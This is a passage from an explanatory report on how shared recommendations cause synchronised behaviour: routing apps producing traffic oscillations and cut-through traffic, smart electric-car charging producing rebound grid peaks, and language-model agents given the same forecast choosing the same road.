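Swings occur mainly in heavy traffic. Below an inflow of about 0.99, or 76% of capacity, k is smaller than c and a small imbalance does not grow, however long the delay. At an inflow of 1.25, close to capacity, the critical delay is only 2.4.

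These delays are long. If the empty road takes 10 minutes, a critical delay of 5.5 means the information is 55 minutes old. But Krall and colleagues assumed that drivers react mildly. If drivers respond five times as strongly, so that fewer than 1% choose a road that appears slower by one unit, the critical delay at an inflow of 1.1 falls to about 0.67, or less than seven minutes on the same road. An app whose users all accept the top recommendation is closer to this second case.

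Krall and colleagues also simulated individual cars on a five-by-five grid of intersections. Cars appeared at random, and each driver chose among the shortest paths once, at the start of the trip. The central streets filled more than the outer ones, and longer information delays lowered the amount of traffic the grid could carry. With long delays, alternative routes showed the same growing swings as in the two-road model. They did not test the model against real traffic, so the evidence remains theoretical.

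### Averaged information and uninformed drivers

An app can reduce the overreaction by showing travel times averaged over a period instead of the latest measurement, so that a short peak in travel time diverts fewer drivers. But an average includes older data, which adds to the delay. In the two-road model, averaging always reduced the traffic the roads could carry when the information was only one time unit old. At a delay of five time units, it helped only if the averaging period was long enough, and at a delay of ten, it almost always helped. Averaging also means that drivers learn of a new jam later and may be sent into it.

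Another option is to inform fewer drivers. In the grid simulations, drivers without information chose at random among the shortest paths, which offset some of the overreaction by informed drivers. When the information was old, the network could carry the most traffic with only some drivers informed. At a delay of 15, informing no one could be better than informing everyone. But when the information was nearly up to date, every reduction in the share of informed drivers made congestion more likely.

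Uninformed drivers lose time. If one of two roads takes twice as long as the other when both are empty, a driver who picks at random will take the slower one half the time. These drivers could also install a different app, so a single provider may be unable to keep them uninformed.

### Swings without a delay

Traffic can oscillate even when an app's information is current. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) models an app that always knows the current traffic and updates each driver's route at the next junction, but the share of drivers on each road changes gradually as people shift towards the faster option.

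In their two-road example both roads are congested, so that cars leave each one at a fixed maximum rate C. Let p be the share of arriving drivers who take road 1, λ the total inflow, and z the density of cars on road 2 minus the density on road 1. Then

dz/dt = (1 − 2p)λ and dp/dt = p(1 − p)z.

If p, the share of drivers choosing road 1, is 0.9 when the two roads are equally full, road 1 keeps filling because most drivers are still choosing it. p falls only as road 1 becomes slower than road 2. When p reaches one half, road 1 is at its fullest relative to road 2, so drivers keep switching to road 2 and the imbalance reverses.

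These swings neither grow nor die out. Along any path of the system, the quantity

½z² − λ[ln p + ln(1 − p)]

stays constant, so traffic returns to where it started and repeats the cycle. (The paper prints a minus sign between the logarithms, but only their sum makes the quantity constant.) A larger initial disturbance therefore produces permanently larger swings. Bianchin and Pasqualetti proved more generally that the equilibria in their model are "marginally stable", which means that a small disturbance stays small but need not disappear.

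The two-road result depends on both roads remaining congested. The total number of cars on them changes at the rate λ − 2C, so if the inflow is even slightly below their combined capacity, the queues eventually clear, and the swings then die out. Lasting swings also appeared in a simulated network of seven roads with no capacity limits, so they can occur without inflow matching capacity.

Bianchin and Pasqualetti compared their model with sensor data from two parallel motorways in Southern California, the SR60 and the I10, on Friday 6 March 2020. The traffic densities on the two roads were consistent with the model. However, the data cover only one day, and the sensors did not record which drivers were using an app. The shares of drivers choosing each motorway came from the model. Similar traffic patterns could arise if drivers listened to radio reports, or if demand changed during the day.

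Their remedy limits how fast the app reroutes drivers. They multiply the rate of change of the shares at each junction by a factor that depends on congestion. In their example, the factor is zero when no road ahead is slower than at equilibrium and increases with the excess travel time. The equilibrium doesn't change, but traffic now settles there, as it did in the simulation of the seven-road network.

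One drawback is that drivers sometimes stay on a route after a faster one has opened up. The operator also needs to know the equilibrium travel times, which change with demand, roadworks and weather. The proof assumes that more cars leave a road as the predicted travel time from it rises, which is hard to reconcile with a road already at capacity.

### Traffic that settles with a queue outside

Steady traffic can still be inefficient. In the model by Toso and colleagues, some drivers follow an app and the rest split between two routes in fixed proportions. Each route has a maximum capacity, and cars that cannot enter wait on the access road. Traffic on the two routes always settles, but the queue on the access road can grow without limit.

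Suppose 3,000 cars arrive per hour and each of two routes can carry 2,000. Drivers without the app split evenly, while those with it choose route 1, which is so much shorter that it remains faster even when full. If a share α of drivers use the app, 1,500 + 1,500α cars per hour head for route 1, which exceeds its capacity when α is above one third. At α = ½, 2,250 cars per hour try to enter route 1, so its queue grows by 250 cars an hour, although route 2 has room for another 1,250.

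Toso and colleagues proved that this can happen when demand is high and app users follow the recommendations closely. At lower demand, all cars get through, but too many app users can still raise the average travel time if one route is faster than the other when both are empty. As in Pigou's example, they crowd onto the route that is better for each of them. The team's detailed traffic simulations supported the theory, but they made no measurements on real roads.

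### Simulations of commercial services

Most traffic models use an invented routing rule, because researchers cannot inspect the algorithms of commercial apps. Cornacchia and colleagues instead requested actual routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, using TomTom's fastest, shortest and most fuel-efficient options. They then simulated drivers following these routes in Florence, Milan and Rome during the morning peak.

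The trips came from GPS records of private cars, and an open-source simulator modelled how the cars interacted at junctions, at traffic lights and in queues. The researchers increased the share of drivers following a navigation service from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and ran each setting ten times with different drivers assigned to the service. To imitate the other drivers' imperfect knowledge, the simulator multiplied each road's travel time by a random factor between 1 and 5, then gave them the route that was fastest by those altered times.

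Route diversity here means the number of road segments that at least one car used. Low adoption increased it by about 1% at most. It fell once adoption passed a threshold between about 25% and 50%, because the services tended to recommend the same efficient roads for similar trips. The table shows the changes relative to a city in which nobody follows the service. Ranges show differences between services.

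| City | Route diversity at full adoption, heavy traffic | CO₂ per car at full adoption, light traffic | CO₂ per car, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% lower | 2.2–5% lower | Lowest at 70–80% adoption |
| Milan | 3.8–6.9% lower | 6.6–11.1% lower | Google Maps and TomTom: 19–22% lower at full adoption. Bing Maps and Mapbox: lowest at 60–70% adoption |
| Rome | 9.7–14.3% lower | From 3.7% lower to 2.4% higher | Lowest at 20–70% adoption. Above that, up to 9.1% higher with some services |

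Whether using fewer routes raised emissions seems to have depended on how busy those routes already were. In Milan, the services moved traffic onto major roads that had been lightly used, and most of the emissions benefit remained. In Rome, they added cars to major roads that were already busy. An experiment on an artificial grid supports this explanation. Emissions kept falling as route diversity declined when all cars made the same trip, but the benefit levelled off when two streams of traffic crossed in the middle.

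TomTom's fuel-saving routes followed the same pattern as the others. A route that uses the least fuel for one car can stop doing so when everyone takes it. Using several services at once didn't help much, because their routes overlapped by 76% on average.

Cornacchia and colleagues report that, in Google's simulation of Salt Lake City, its routing reduced travel time by 6.5% and CO₂ emissions by 1.7%. This more favourable result is consistent with the benefits at low adoption. A study of one city at one level of adoption can easily find either a benefit or a harm.

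All the figures in the table come from simulations based on real route recommendations, with simulated cars, driver compliance and emissions. The GPS records covered only 2–5% of registered vehicles, and the emissions model treated every car as the same type of petrol car. The comparison also depends on assumptions about how people would drive without an app, although the results were similar when the researchers varied how much the drivers knew.

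More importantly, the simulations contain no feedback loop. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic and could not react to jams caused by their own recommendations. The researchers think the real effects are probably larger. But live information could also move drivers away from overloaded roads, so the simulations could either overstate or understate the effects. Measuring these effects on real streets is difficult because an experiment by one provider leaves out everyone who doesn't use its app, though Google has run one in ten cities.

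### Forecasts that include the recommended routes

Li and colleagues propose a system that combines forecasting with routing. It records the routes it has recommended, uses them to calculate how many cars will be on each road at each moment, and calculates travel times from those numbers. It can then predict a jam that its own recommendations would cause and change some of those recommendations before the cars get there.

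The system starts by giving every driver the individually fastest route. It simulates the resulting traffic, selects some of the trips through congested roads, finds new routes for them and repeats the process. In tests on a map of Beijing, total travel time fell with each round. When the system rerouted 10% of trips at a time, it reached its best result after eight to ten rounds. Rerouting 30% reduced travel time fastest but was very unstable, and rerouting 1% or less was slow. As with the train forecasts that moved only halfway to the latest count, moderate steps avoided overshooting, although here the overshooting happens only in the simulation and does not delay any drivers.

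Computing time is a practical obstacle, because the system has to recalculate traffic while people wait for directions. Li and colleagues could add 1,000 new routes to a simulation with a million existing ones in about a second, whereas a complete recalculation took several minutes.

The tests assume that drivers follow the routes they are given, and the method is evaluated by simulated travel times. Li and colleagues defend the use of simulation by arguing that real data are scarce and cannot cover situations that have never occurred. A provider in a real city would also have to estimate the traffic from drivers who don't use its app.

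Drivers are no longer guaranteed the fastest available route, because some will get a longer one so that others save more time. If there are too many trips for rerouting alone to prevent congestion, the system can also suggest different departure times. Drivers who notice that a rival app gives them a faster route have a reason to switch, as in Pigou's example.

### Side streets and the people who live there

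City authorities can also spread traffic by making the main roads less attractive. Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks*, calculated how many distinct, reasonably fast routes are available in 56 cities. Motorways and ring roads reduced the number of such routes nearby because they are much faster than the alternatives. In most of the cities, lower simulated speed limits on these roads increased the number of routes, and moderate cuts had little effect on travel times. The calculation doesn't account for who lives along the additional routes.

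Traffic engineers call cars that pass through a residential neighbourhood without starting or ending their trip there "cut-through traffic". Residents may face noise, pollution and a higher risk of accidents. These harms are a side effect of an app that minimises travel time, and also an externality, since the residents may not use the app.

A small example shows how the interests of residents conflict with those of drivers. Suppose 3,000 cars per hour want to cross a town. The main road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 200 cars per hour, and a residential street takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars per hour. Without an app, everyone stays on the main road and needs 25 minutes. With an app, drivers move to the residential street until both routes take equally long. At that point, 400 cars per hour use the residential street and everyone needs 23 minutes.

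The system optimum would be worse for the residents. Total travel time is lowest when 500 cars per hour use the side street, which reduces the average to about 22.9 minutes. The "system" includes only the drivers, so replacing selfish routing with the optimum can increase traffic past people's homes. If the app instead treated the side street as five minutes slower than it is, only 200 cars per hour would use it. Their trip would take 19 minutes, while the trip on the main road would take 24, one minute longer than with ordinary app routing.

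Findings differ on whether apps generally push traffic onto small roads. Toso and colleagues cite earlier models in which traffic shifts from main roads to secondary ones as the share of informed drivers grows. In the Italian simulations, the services instead moved traffic towards motorways and major roads, which harms the residents who live beside them. These roads make up about 6% of the network, but as adoption rose from 0% to 100%, their share of emissions increased from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome.

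On a typical day the main road is often the fastest, so an app draws drivers to it who would otherwise have taken smaller roads. But when the main road jams, the app uses live information to send some of them through the nearest neighbourhood. The Italian simulations used typical traffic, so they could not reproduce this diversion.

The best-known complaint came from Leonia, a New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge to New York. In 2017 local officials blamed navigation apps for sending bridge traffic through residential streets, where some people had trouble getting out of their driveways. The borough decided to close about 60 streets to non-residents during rush hours, starting in January 2018.

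The complaints are evidence of the burden on residents, but not of how much of it the apps caused. Drivers knew short cuts before they had smartphones, and growing traffic at the bridge would push more of them onto side streets even without apps. A fall in traffic after the closures would not show the apps' share either, because the closures applied to all non-residents, whether or not they used an app. Estimating that share would require traffic counts from before and after the apps spread, counts from comparable streets that the apps did not recommend, and preferably the providers' records of suggested routes.

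## Electric car charging: many devices answering the same price

Electric cars charging on the same street share a cable and a transformer, which connects the street to the wider grid. A home charger often draws 11 kW, which is more than the peak load of a typical single-family home, according to *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026). A car usually stays at home for many hours, but recharging it after a typical day's driving takes less than one. A smart charger uses the spare time to wait for cheap electricity.

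### How a charger picks its hours

The charger needs to know the price in each hour, how much energy the battery needs and when the car will leave. On a tariff that follows the wholesale market, the prices come from an auction held the day before. The driver can enter the departure time, or the software can predict it from earlier sessions. The software then chooses the charging power Pₜ in each hour t to minimise the cost

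Σ pₜPₜ, subject to Σ Pₜ = E and 0 ≤ Pₜ ≤ Pₘₐₓ.

Here pₜ is the price, E is the energy needed, Pₘₐₓ is the charger's maximum power, and both sums run from the hour the driver plugs in to the hour of departure.

The cheapest way to charge a car is to rank the hours when it is plugged in by price and charge at full power in the lowest-priced ones. A car that needs 22 kWh from an 11 kW charger will charge during the two cheapest hours. If these are from 2 to 4 a.m., it will charge then whether the driver came home at 5 p.m. or at midnight, as long as the car doesn't leave before 4.

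In *Dynamic Grid Tariffs for Electric Vehicle Charging*, Brinkel, Markotić and colleagues describe a working system at public charging stations in Utrecht. Its software predicted when each connected car would leave and how much energy it would need, and updated these predictions and the charging schedule every ten minutes. The operators made the schedules cautious because a car that leaves earlier than predicted may not have enough charge. They left out drivers who rarely used the stations. They also kept the current above a minimum, since many cars otherwise go into an idle mode and stop responding.

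### Why the natural spread of demand disappears

Suppose 50 cars on a street each need half an hour of charging, and their drivers plug in at random times over a six-hour evening. On average about four cars charge at any moment, and more than eight charge at once only about 2% of the time. At 11 kW each, eight cars draw 88 kW. If all 50 chargers start together in the same cheap hour, they draw 550 kW.

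Hirth simulated a local grid of 100 German homes. Before any cars responded to prices, its import peak was 143 kW, including demand from 20 electric cars that charged without regard to price. The import peak is the flow from the wider grid into the local one, here averaged over the 1% of hours in the year when it was highest.

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, explain the effect with a rule from the 1960s for sizing transformers. The capacity that a transformer needs is

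q = Σ (q̄ᵢ + λKᵢσᵢ),

where the sum covers all the households it serves. For household i, q̄ᵢ is the average peak demand, σᵢ measures how much demand varies, and Kᵢ measures how closely this variation coincides with that of the whole group. The factor λ is a safety margin.

A home charger makes a household's electricity demand vary more because it draws so much power at once. When neighbours charge at unrelated times, much of this variation cancels out across the street. A shared price makes their charging times coincide more, so the street needs a larger transformer even if nobody uses more electricity.

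Drivers can add to the effect by preferring to plug in on cheap nights. In a Norwegian simulation that Hirth reviewed, the combined peak of 100 cars was 20% of the highest possible value under a flat price and 31% under an hourly price. When the simulated drivers also had this preference, the peak rose to 46%.

The resulting rebound peak is a side effect of minimising each household's bill. It is also an externality, because grid operators pass the cost of larger cables and transformers on to all their customers, including those without a car.

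### What simulations and field studies found

Hirth started with more than 300 papers and found 44 that measured how price-responsive charging affects local grids. Of these, 38 are simulations. By his classification, 32 of the simulations found a new peak, five found one only in part, and one found none. The one that found none, from Northern Ireland, did not examine when cars charge within the cheap hours, so it could not have detected a peak at the start of those hours.

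Most of the studies in the review predicted that the import peak would double, and some predicted that it would rise three- to fivefold. In a simulation of 400 households in Massachusetts, the rebound peak exceeded the old evening peak once 15% of households had an electric car.

However, 34 of the 38 simulations assume that prices stay the same no matter how many cars respond to them. This is reasonable for one car, but Hirth argues that it is wrong for a national fleet, because millions of cars charging in the cheapest hour would make that hour more expensive.

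The six remaining studies use field experiments or meter data. Five of them found a new peak, although none measured a large fleet responding to wholesale prices.

Bailey and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 202 electric cars in Alberta. One group received 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home during off-peak hours, which began at 10 p.m. and 10 a.m. The researchers assigned cars to imaginary transformers of ten cars each, because too few participants lived near one another. They then measured how far demand exceeded each transformer's capacity. This excess fell by about 70% in peak hours but rose by 133% off-peak. The night-time excess was larger than the evening excess had been before the experiment.

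*Alternatieve nettarieven kunnen piekvraag sturen en netcongestie verminderen* (Dijkstra, Kopányi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shift in a Dutch trial that randomly divided 611 households with electric cars into three groups. One group paid €0.25 for each kilowatt-hour drawn above a limit of 5 kW at any time, another paid this charge only between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m., and the third never paid it. Households with the timed charge used less in the priced hours and much more after 2 a.m., but did not lower their own highest peaks. According to Hirth's summary, the new overloads in clusters of ten households outweighed the relief during the priced hours.

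Becker, Smet and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of electric vehicles, heat pumps, and solar panels on low-voltage feeders*, combined 42,089 smart meter profiles from Flanders with constructed networks. Groups of homes with high-power car charging reached their winter peak between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m., which the researchers attributed to the cheaper night tariff. Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from uncoordinated smart charging of EVs*, placed the charging data of 96 British households in simulated networks. A new peak appeared at about 1 a.m. once 20% of homes had an electric car, and it exceeded the evening peak once more than 30% did.

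In these four studies, the cheap hours were fixed in advance. Charging at 2 a.m. could not make 2 a.m. more expensive, so the price feedback in Hirth's argument could not occur. The studies are good evidence against fixed cheap periods but provide little evidence about prices that change every day.

The other two studies involve hourly wholesale prices, and their results differ. Brylle, Andersen and Madsen (2026), in *Scaling Demand-Side Flexibility Through Dynamic Tariffs*, examined loads in the area served by the Danish grid company Cerius-Radius, where one of them works. According to Hirth's summary, 76% of overloads occurred at night, when prices were low. But the residential data cover one substation for one week, and its customers also paid a network charge with fixed cheap hours, which may have led them to use power at the same times.

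In Utrecht, smart charging reduced congestion from 1.6% to 1.3% of the time. The real transformers had capacity to spare, so Brinkel and colleagues measured congestion against a lower, virtual limit. The software minimised the wholesale price plus a network charge that rose with the load on the transformer. In simulations, responding to wholesale prices alone worked nearly as well, with congestion 1.0% of the time compared with 0.9% with the network charge, because the hours with the highest wholesale prices usually also had the highest local loads. This benefit may not last when many more cars charge in the same cheap hours.

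### A price that responds to charging

Hirth's model makes the wholesale price depend on residual load, the demand that remains after subtracting wind and solar generation. In hour t, the price is

pₜ = aRₜ³ + εₜ.

Here Rₜ is the national residual load in gigawatts, including the effect of charging cars and other storage. The term εₜ covers price movements that residual load doesn't explain. Hirth estimated a = 0.0018 from 2025 German prices in euros per megawatt-hour. The cubic form means an extra gigawatt raises the price more when residual load is already high, because more expensive power stations have to run.

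In the model, half the households own a car that responds to prices, or 9.5 million cars across 190,000 identical local grids. Each car needs about 5 kWh a day from its home charger, or 48 GWh for the whole fleet. The table applies Hirth's price formula, without εₜ, to an invented night with six hours available for charging. For simplicity, the cars only charge that night, and no other storage operates.

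| Hour | Residual load before charging | Price before charging | Charging per local grid, fixed prices | Charging per local grid, responding prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–1 a.m. | 28 GW | €40 | 0 kWh | 21 kWh |
| 1–2 a.m. | 25 GW | €28 | 0 kWh | 37 kWh |
| 2–3 a.m. | 22 GW | €19 | 0 kWh | 53 kWh |
| 3–4 a.m. | 20 GW | €14 | 253 kWh | 63 kWh |
| 4–5 a.m. | 22 GW | €19 | 0 kWh | 53 kWh |
| 5–6 a.m. | 27 GW | €35 | 0 kWh | 26 kWh |

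With fixed prices, every car charges between 3 and 4 a.m. This would raise residual load in that hour from 20 to 68 GW, and the formula would give a price of €566 per megawatt-hour. Any driver could save money by charging in another hour, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

When prices respond to demand, cars fill the cheapest hour until its price matches the next cheapest. They then fill both hours, whose prices rise together until they match the third, and so on. By the end, all six hours have a residual load of 32 GW and a price of €59, so no driver can save by switching hours. The busiest hour gets a quarter of the charging instead of all of it.

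This is a fixed point, because the prices lead to a pattern of charging that leads back to the same prices. It resembles the stable point in repeated forecasting and the user equilibrium in road traffic.

Hirth's full model covers a year of hourly data and includes driving patterns, solar panels and large-scale storage. The cars can also feed electricity back to the house or grid ("vehicle-to-grid"). Each household minimises its bill, and the model finds the prices and charging schedules that are consistent with each other.

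At 50% adoption, the import peak rises from 143 kW to roughly 600 kW with fixed prices, but only to about 180 kW with responding prices. The cars also raise electricity consumption by 18%. Adjusted for that increase, the peak rises by 260% with fixed prices and by 5% with responding ones.

With few cars, the peak falls slightly in both versions because the cars charge outside the evening. As adoption grows, the peak returns to its original level at 5–10% adoption when prices are fixed, but not until about 35% when prices respond.

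Responding prices also reduce trading by the cars, because a smaller gap between cheap and expensive hours means owners earn less by storing electricity and selling it later. Charging then depends more on each home's trips and solar panels, which differ from home to home, and this restores some of the natural spread. The peak flow out of the street, from cars and solar panels feeding the grid, falls by 6% instead of rising by 115%.

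Three of the four earlier simulations with responding prices point in the same direction as this result but suggest a smaller effect. A Dutch simulation found no new peak when there was little wind power, but a 47% higher peak when there was a lot. A Swiss simulation found more overloads than under a flat tariff when renewable supply was medium or high. In a German simulation, the national charging peak was 75% higher with fixed prices than with responding prices, but responding prices still left some charging that had to be moved to protect transformers. The fourth simulation adjusted the price to the load on a single small grid, which addresses the problem more directly than a national price does.

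### Testing the result

Hirth repeated the simulation under many other assumptions. The table shows some of the results, all at 50% local adoption and adjusted for consumption.

| Assumption | Import peak, fixed prices | Import peak, responding prices |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | +260% | +5% |
| Cars can only charge | +119% | −6% |
| Cars plan one day ahead instead of a month | +259% | +3% |
| 22 kW chargers instead of 11 kW | +549% | +8% |
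| Single highest hour of the year | +215% | +18% |
| Measured household loads from Zurich | +344% | +41% |
| More wind, solar, storage and demand, as expected for 2035 | +264% | +43% |
| Only half of local grids have this many cars | +260% | +42% |
| Only a quarter of local grids have this many cars | +260% | +78% |

Uneven adoption weakens the result most. If half the households on a street have a responsive car but few other streets have them, the national price does little to prevent a peak on that street, because the whole fleet is too small to raise the price much. Bailey and colleagues note that early buyers of electric cars tend to live near one another. Large rebound peaks are therefore most likely while electric cars are common in some neighbourhoods but still rare nationally.

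High charging power matters less than it does in the fixed-price figures. If every car in the country has a 22 kW charger, the national price response also grows, and the local peak rises by only 8%. Hirth still lists high power among the risks. If a few streets had fast chargers while the rest of the country had slower ones, those streets would have the same problem as streets with a local cluster of cars, and the 22 kW run doesn't cover that case.

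Shortening the planning period to a day hardly changes the outcome, but the simulated households still know that day's prices, trips and sunshine perfectly. With the Utrecht system, which had to predict departures, congestion occurred 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.9% in a simulation with perfect knowledge. Operators charge cars earlier when departures are uncertain, which pushes demand back towards the evening. A wrong weather forecast could instead make every car charge in the same hour.

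The result depends heavily on whether electricity retailers anticipate the shift in charging. They buy electricity in the day-ahead auction, before their customers' chargers receive the prices. If they expect charging to move to cheap hours, they can bid for more electricity in those hours, and the published price already reflects the extra demand. If they don't, the published price stays low, many cars charge in those hours, and the retailers have to buy the missing electricity at short notice.

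Hirth assumes that retailers predict the response correctly, although he mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not. Buying electricity at short notice is expensive, so they have good reason to learn. But as with repeated forecasts of train crowding, the market may not reach an equilibrium even if one exists. Retailers who plan from yesterday's pattern could shift the rush from one hour to another.

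Charging could peak even if the market reached the equilibrium. In the six-hour example, every hour then has the same price, so a car has no financial reason to prefer one over another. Hirth's local grids are identical, and each takes an equal share of the national charging in every hour. Real chargers need a rule for choosing among equally cheap hours, and if they all chose the first one, the peak would return.

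The study is a preprint that Hirth has submitted to a journal. It received no funding, though he is managing director of a consultancy that advises companies in the electricity sector.

Field data could settle much of this. Researchers would need hourly loads from many real transformers in a market where enough cars respond to wholesale prices to change those prices. They could randomly assign hourly or flat tariffs to whole neighbourhoods and compare streets with many and few electric cars. Retailers' bids would show whether they anticipate the charging. If Hirth is right, price dips should become shallower as the fleet grows, and charging should spread over more hours. Large differences between the electricity retailers bought in advance and the electricity their customers used would count against his assumption.

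### Ways to spread the load

The simplest remedy is a random delay, so that chargers don't all start at the same second. The UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a random delay of up to 10 minutes by default. Chargers must also be capable of delays of up to 30 minutes, with a maximum that can be changed remotely. These figures are from the original regulations, as the official legislation website offers no revised version. According to the charger manufacturer myenergi's *Smart charge point regulations explained*, the default delay doesn't apply while a charger is providing services to the electricity system.

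The regulations define weekday peak hours as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m., which makes 10 p.m. an obvious time to start charging. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, lists such built-in cheap periods and sudden steps in tariffs among the causes of synchronised demand.

A random delay of a few minutes turns a sudden jump in demand into a ramp, which gives power stations and batteries time to react, but it does little to reduce the peak load on a local transformer. If 50 cars each need half an hour and start at random within ten minutes, all of them charge together for 20 minutes. Even if the delays range up to 30 minutes, nearly all the cars overlap at some point. The starts would have to be spread over two and a half hours to keep the expected number charging at once down to ten.

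Staggered tariffs spread charging more widely by starting the cheap period at different times for different homes. In an Australian simulation that Hirth reviewed, a common start at 1 a.m. overloaded 34 of 56 transformers when every home had an electric car, compared with five under a flat tariff. Staggered starts avoided the overloads. However, neighbours pay different prices at the same moment, and the grid company has to redraw the groups of homes as more people buy cars.

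Capacity charges make high power more expensive at any time, which encourages slower charging. In the Dutch trial, the permanent charge reduced consumption above 5 kW by about 17 kWh a month, from an average of 105 kWh. But according to Hirth's summary, it had no effect on the combined load of ten households. A household's peak often occurs when its neighbours are using little, so lowering it may not reduce the peak load on the cable they share. The reduction in consumption above 5 kW also disappeared after the trial.

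Participants in the trial received a monthly budget and kept what they didn't spend, but never had to pay extra, so a real charge might have a stronger effect. But they had volunteered, and were probably more interested in their energy use than most people. Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid operators, helped fund the trial, as did the regulator ACM, where two of the researchers work, and ElaadNL, a research centre for electric car charging.

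Capacity charges performed better in simulations than in the trial. In a Swedish simulation, full electrification of the car fleet raised the average local peak by 73% when cars followed the hourly price, but by only 10% when households also paid for their highest monthly demand. In a report for the industry association smartEn, FTI Consulting found that capacity-based and time-varying network charges reduced the peak by 8–24% at 60% adoption. Simulated households respond perfectly to a charge, which may explain much of the difference from the trial.

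The Utrecht network charge combined the two ideas by limiting how much cheap capacity was available. A forecast of the transformer's load determined how much charging was available at each of three rates. Further charging cost more once the load reached 60% of capacity, and more again above 80%. The cheap rate therefore ran out before everybody could use it. A Dutch ministry subsidised the project, and several of the researchers worked for companies that ran the system.

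Managed charging addresses the cause most directly, because a central system that knows the limit of each transformer schedules the cars one after another. In Alberta, a second group of drivers received 3.5 cents for all home charging and let an app choose the times. The excess over transformer capacity fell by 66% in peak hours and did not change significantly off-peak. The highest demand on a ten-car transformer was on average 17% lower than in the control group, while the off-peak reward had raised it by 24%.

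The managed group lost more cars than the other groups did, 20 of 70 compared with nine of 70 in the off-peak group. Nine of the 20 left after a password problem. When Bailey and colleagues treated every car that left as if it had charged normally, the main results changed little. FortisAlberta, the local electricity distributor, sponsored and managed the experiment, and the researchers also had university and public funding.

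A Dutch pilot provides similar evidence. ElaadNL's *Charge management of electric vehicles at home* (2022) reports that dynamic management reduced the peak on the local grid by 40%, while static management only moved the peak later.

The most optimistic figures come from an analysis of Washington state drivers' data that the consultancy Brattle Group did for EnergyHub, which sells managed charging software. KVIA's *This tech could keep EVs from stressing the grid* reports that Brattle found savings of up to $400 per car each year and room for twice as many cars before the grid needs upgrades. An outside researcher called the reduction in peak loads very promising, but that comment is not an independent test of the figures.

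Managed charging helps the local grid only if the schedule takes the grid's limits into account. Some electricity retailers already control when customers' cars charge, but a retailer that schedules charging only by wholesale price can cause the same rebound peak as chargers responding to prices independently. If several companies manage cars on one transformer, they also have to divide its capacity among themselves. Drivers have to accept that someone else decides when their cars charge.

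## AI agents that receive the same forecast

Chargers that receive the same price and follow the same rule start in the same hour. AI agents, programs in which a language model makes decisions for a user, can also make the same choice at the same time. The model generates each decision, such as which road to take, from instructions called a prompt. Its output is somewhat random, but if many agents run on the same model and receive the same traffic report, their prompts are nearly identical and they can choose the same road.

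Similar answers from AI agents help when two people are trying to find each other, but they do harm on a congested road, where a route is fast only if most other drivers choose a different one.

### The El Farol problem

Economists studied this difficulty long before language models existed. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide each week, without consulting one another, whether to go to a bar. He got the idea from El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come. Everyone knows the past attendance figures and goes only if they expect fewer than 60.

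In the El Farol bar problem, 100 people each decide whether to go to a bar that they enjoy only when it isn't crowded. If they all believe the same forecast, it will be wrong, because all 100 go when they expect a quiet evening and nobody goes when they expect a crowd.

Arthur simulated people who predicted attendance with different rules of thumb, such as that it would be the same as last week or equal to the average of the last four weeks. Each person had a random selection of rules and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average converged to 60. When too many people used rules that predicted a crowd, few came, so the rules that predicted a quiet evening became more accurate and people switched to them.

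This works only if people have different rules. Arthur left open what would happen if they all had the same set. In his model they would then also agree on which rule had been most accurate, so attendance would be either 0 or 100 every week.

### Why copies of a model choose alike

Identical agents can share a road quite well if they choose independently. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, point out that the danger comes from similar reasoning about the same history, which makes choices correlated. Suppose each of N agents takes road A with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ. The variance of the share on road A is

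p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If 50 agents each choose between two roads with equal probability, and choose independently, the share on either road has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. A correlation of only 0.1 between their choices increases it to 17 points. With a correlation of 1, all 50 agents choose the same road as one another.

Copies of a language model tend to agree, even when they are rewarded for differing. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When rewarded for matching another player, copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. When rewarded for giving a different answer, the copies still agreed 27% of the time and people 3.5%.

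The models' written reasoning often included the idea that an obscure answer would be best, so they seem to have had the right strategy but carried it out badly. Pairing different models reduced agreement, as did raising the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, and telling the model to list many answers and pick one at random. People were better at giving different answers than the models were, even when the models ran at extreme temperatures.

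### Four messages on two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, a preprint from September, tested how agents respond to a forecast about one another. In their main experiment, 50 agents chose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. If n of the N agents take a road, the trip takes

20 + 80n/N minutes.

With an even split, everyone's trip takes 60 minutes. This split is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum, so agents that minimise their own travel time have no reason to make the group slower, as they do in Pigou's example.

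Each agent was a separate request to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning turned off. The prompt contained the rules, the agent's own road choices and travel times over the last five days, a traffic message, and an instruction to consider how other drivers might react.

The researchers compared four conditions in ten runs each. Agents received no report, the previous day's travel times on both roads, a tip naming the road that had been less crowded, or the same tip with a warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch to that road, which might then become congested.

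| Message | Median travel time | Agents changing road each day | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 minutes | 99% | 96% |
| Travel times | 71 minutes | 66% | 69% |
| Tip | 64 minutes | 71% | 54% |
| Tip and warning | 95 minutes | 7% | 4% |

If every agent had tossed a coin, the average would have been 60.8 minutes.

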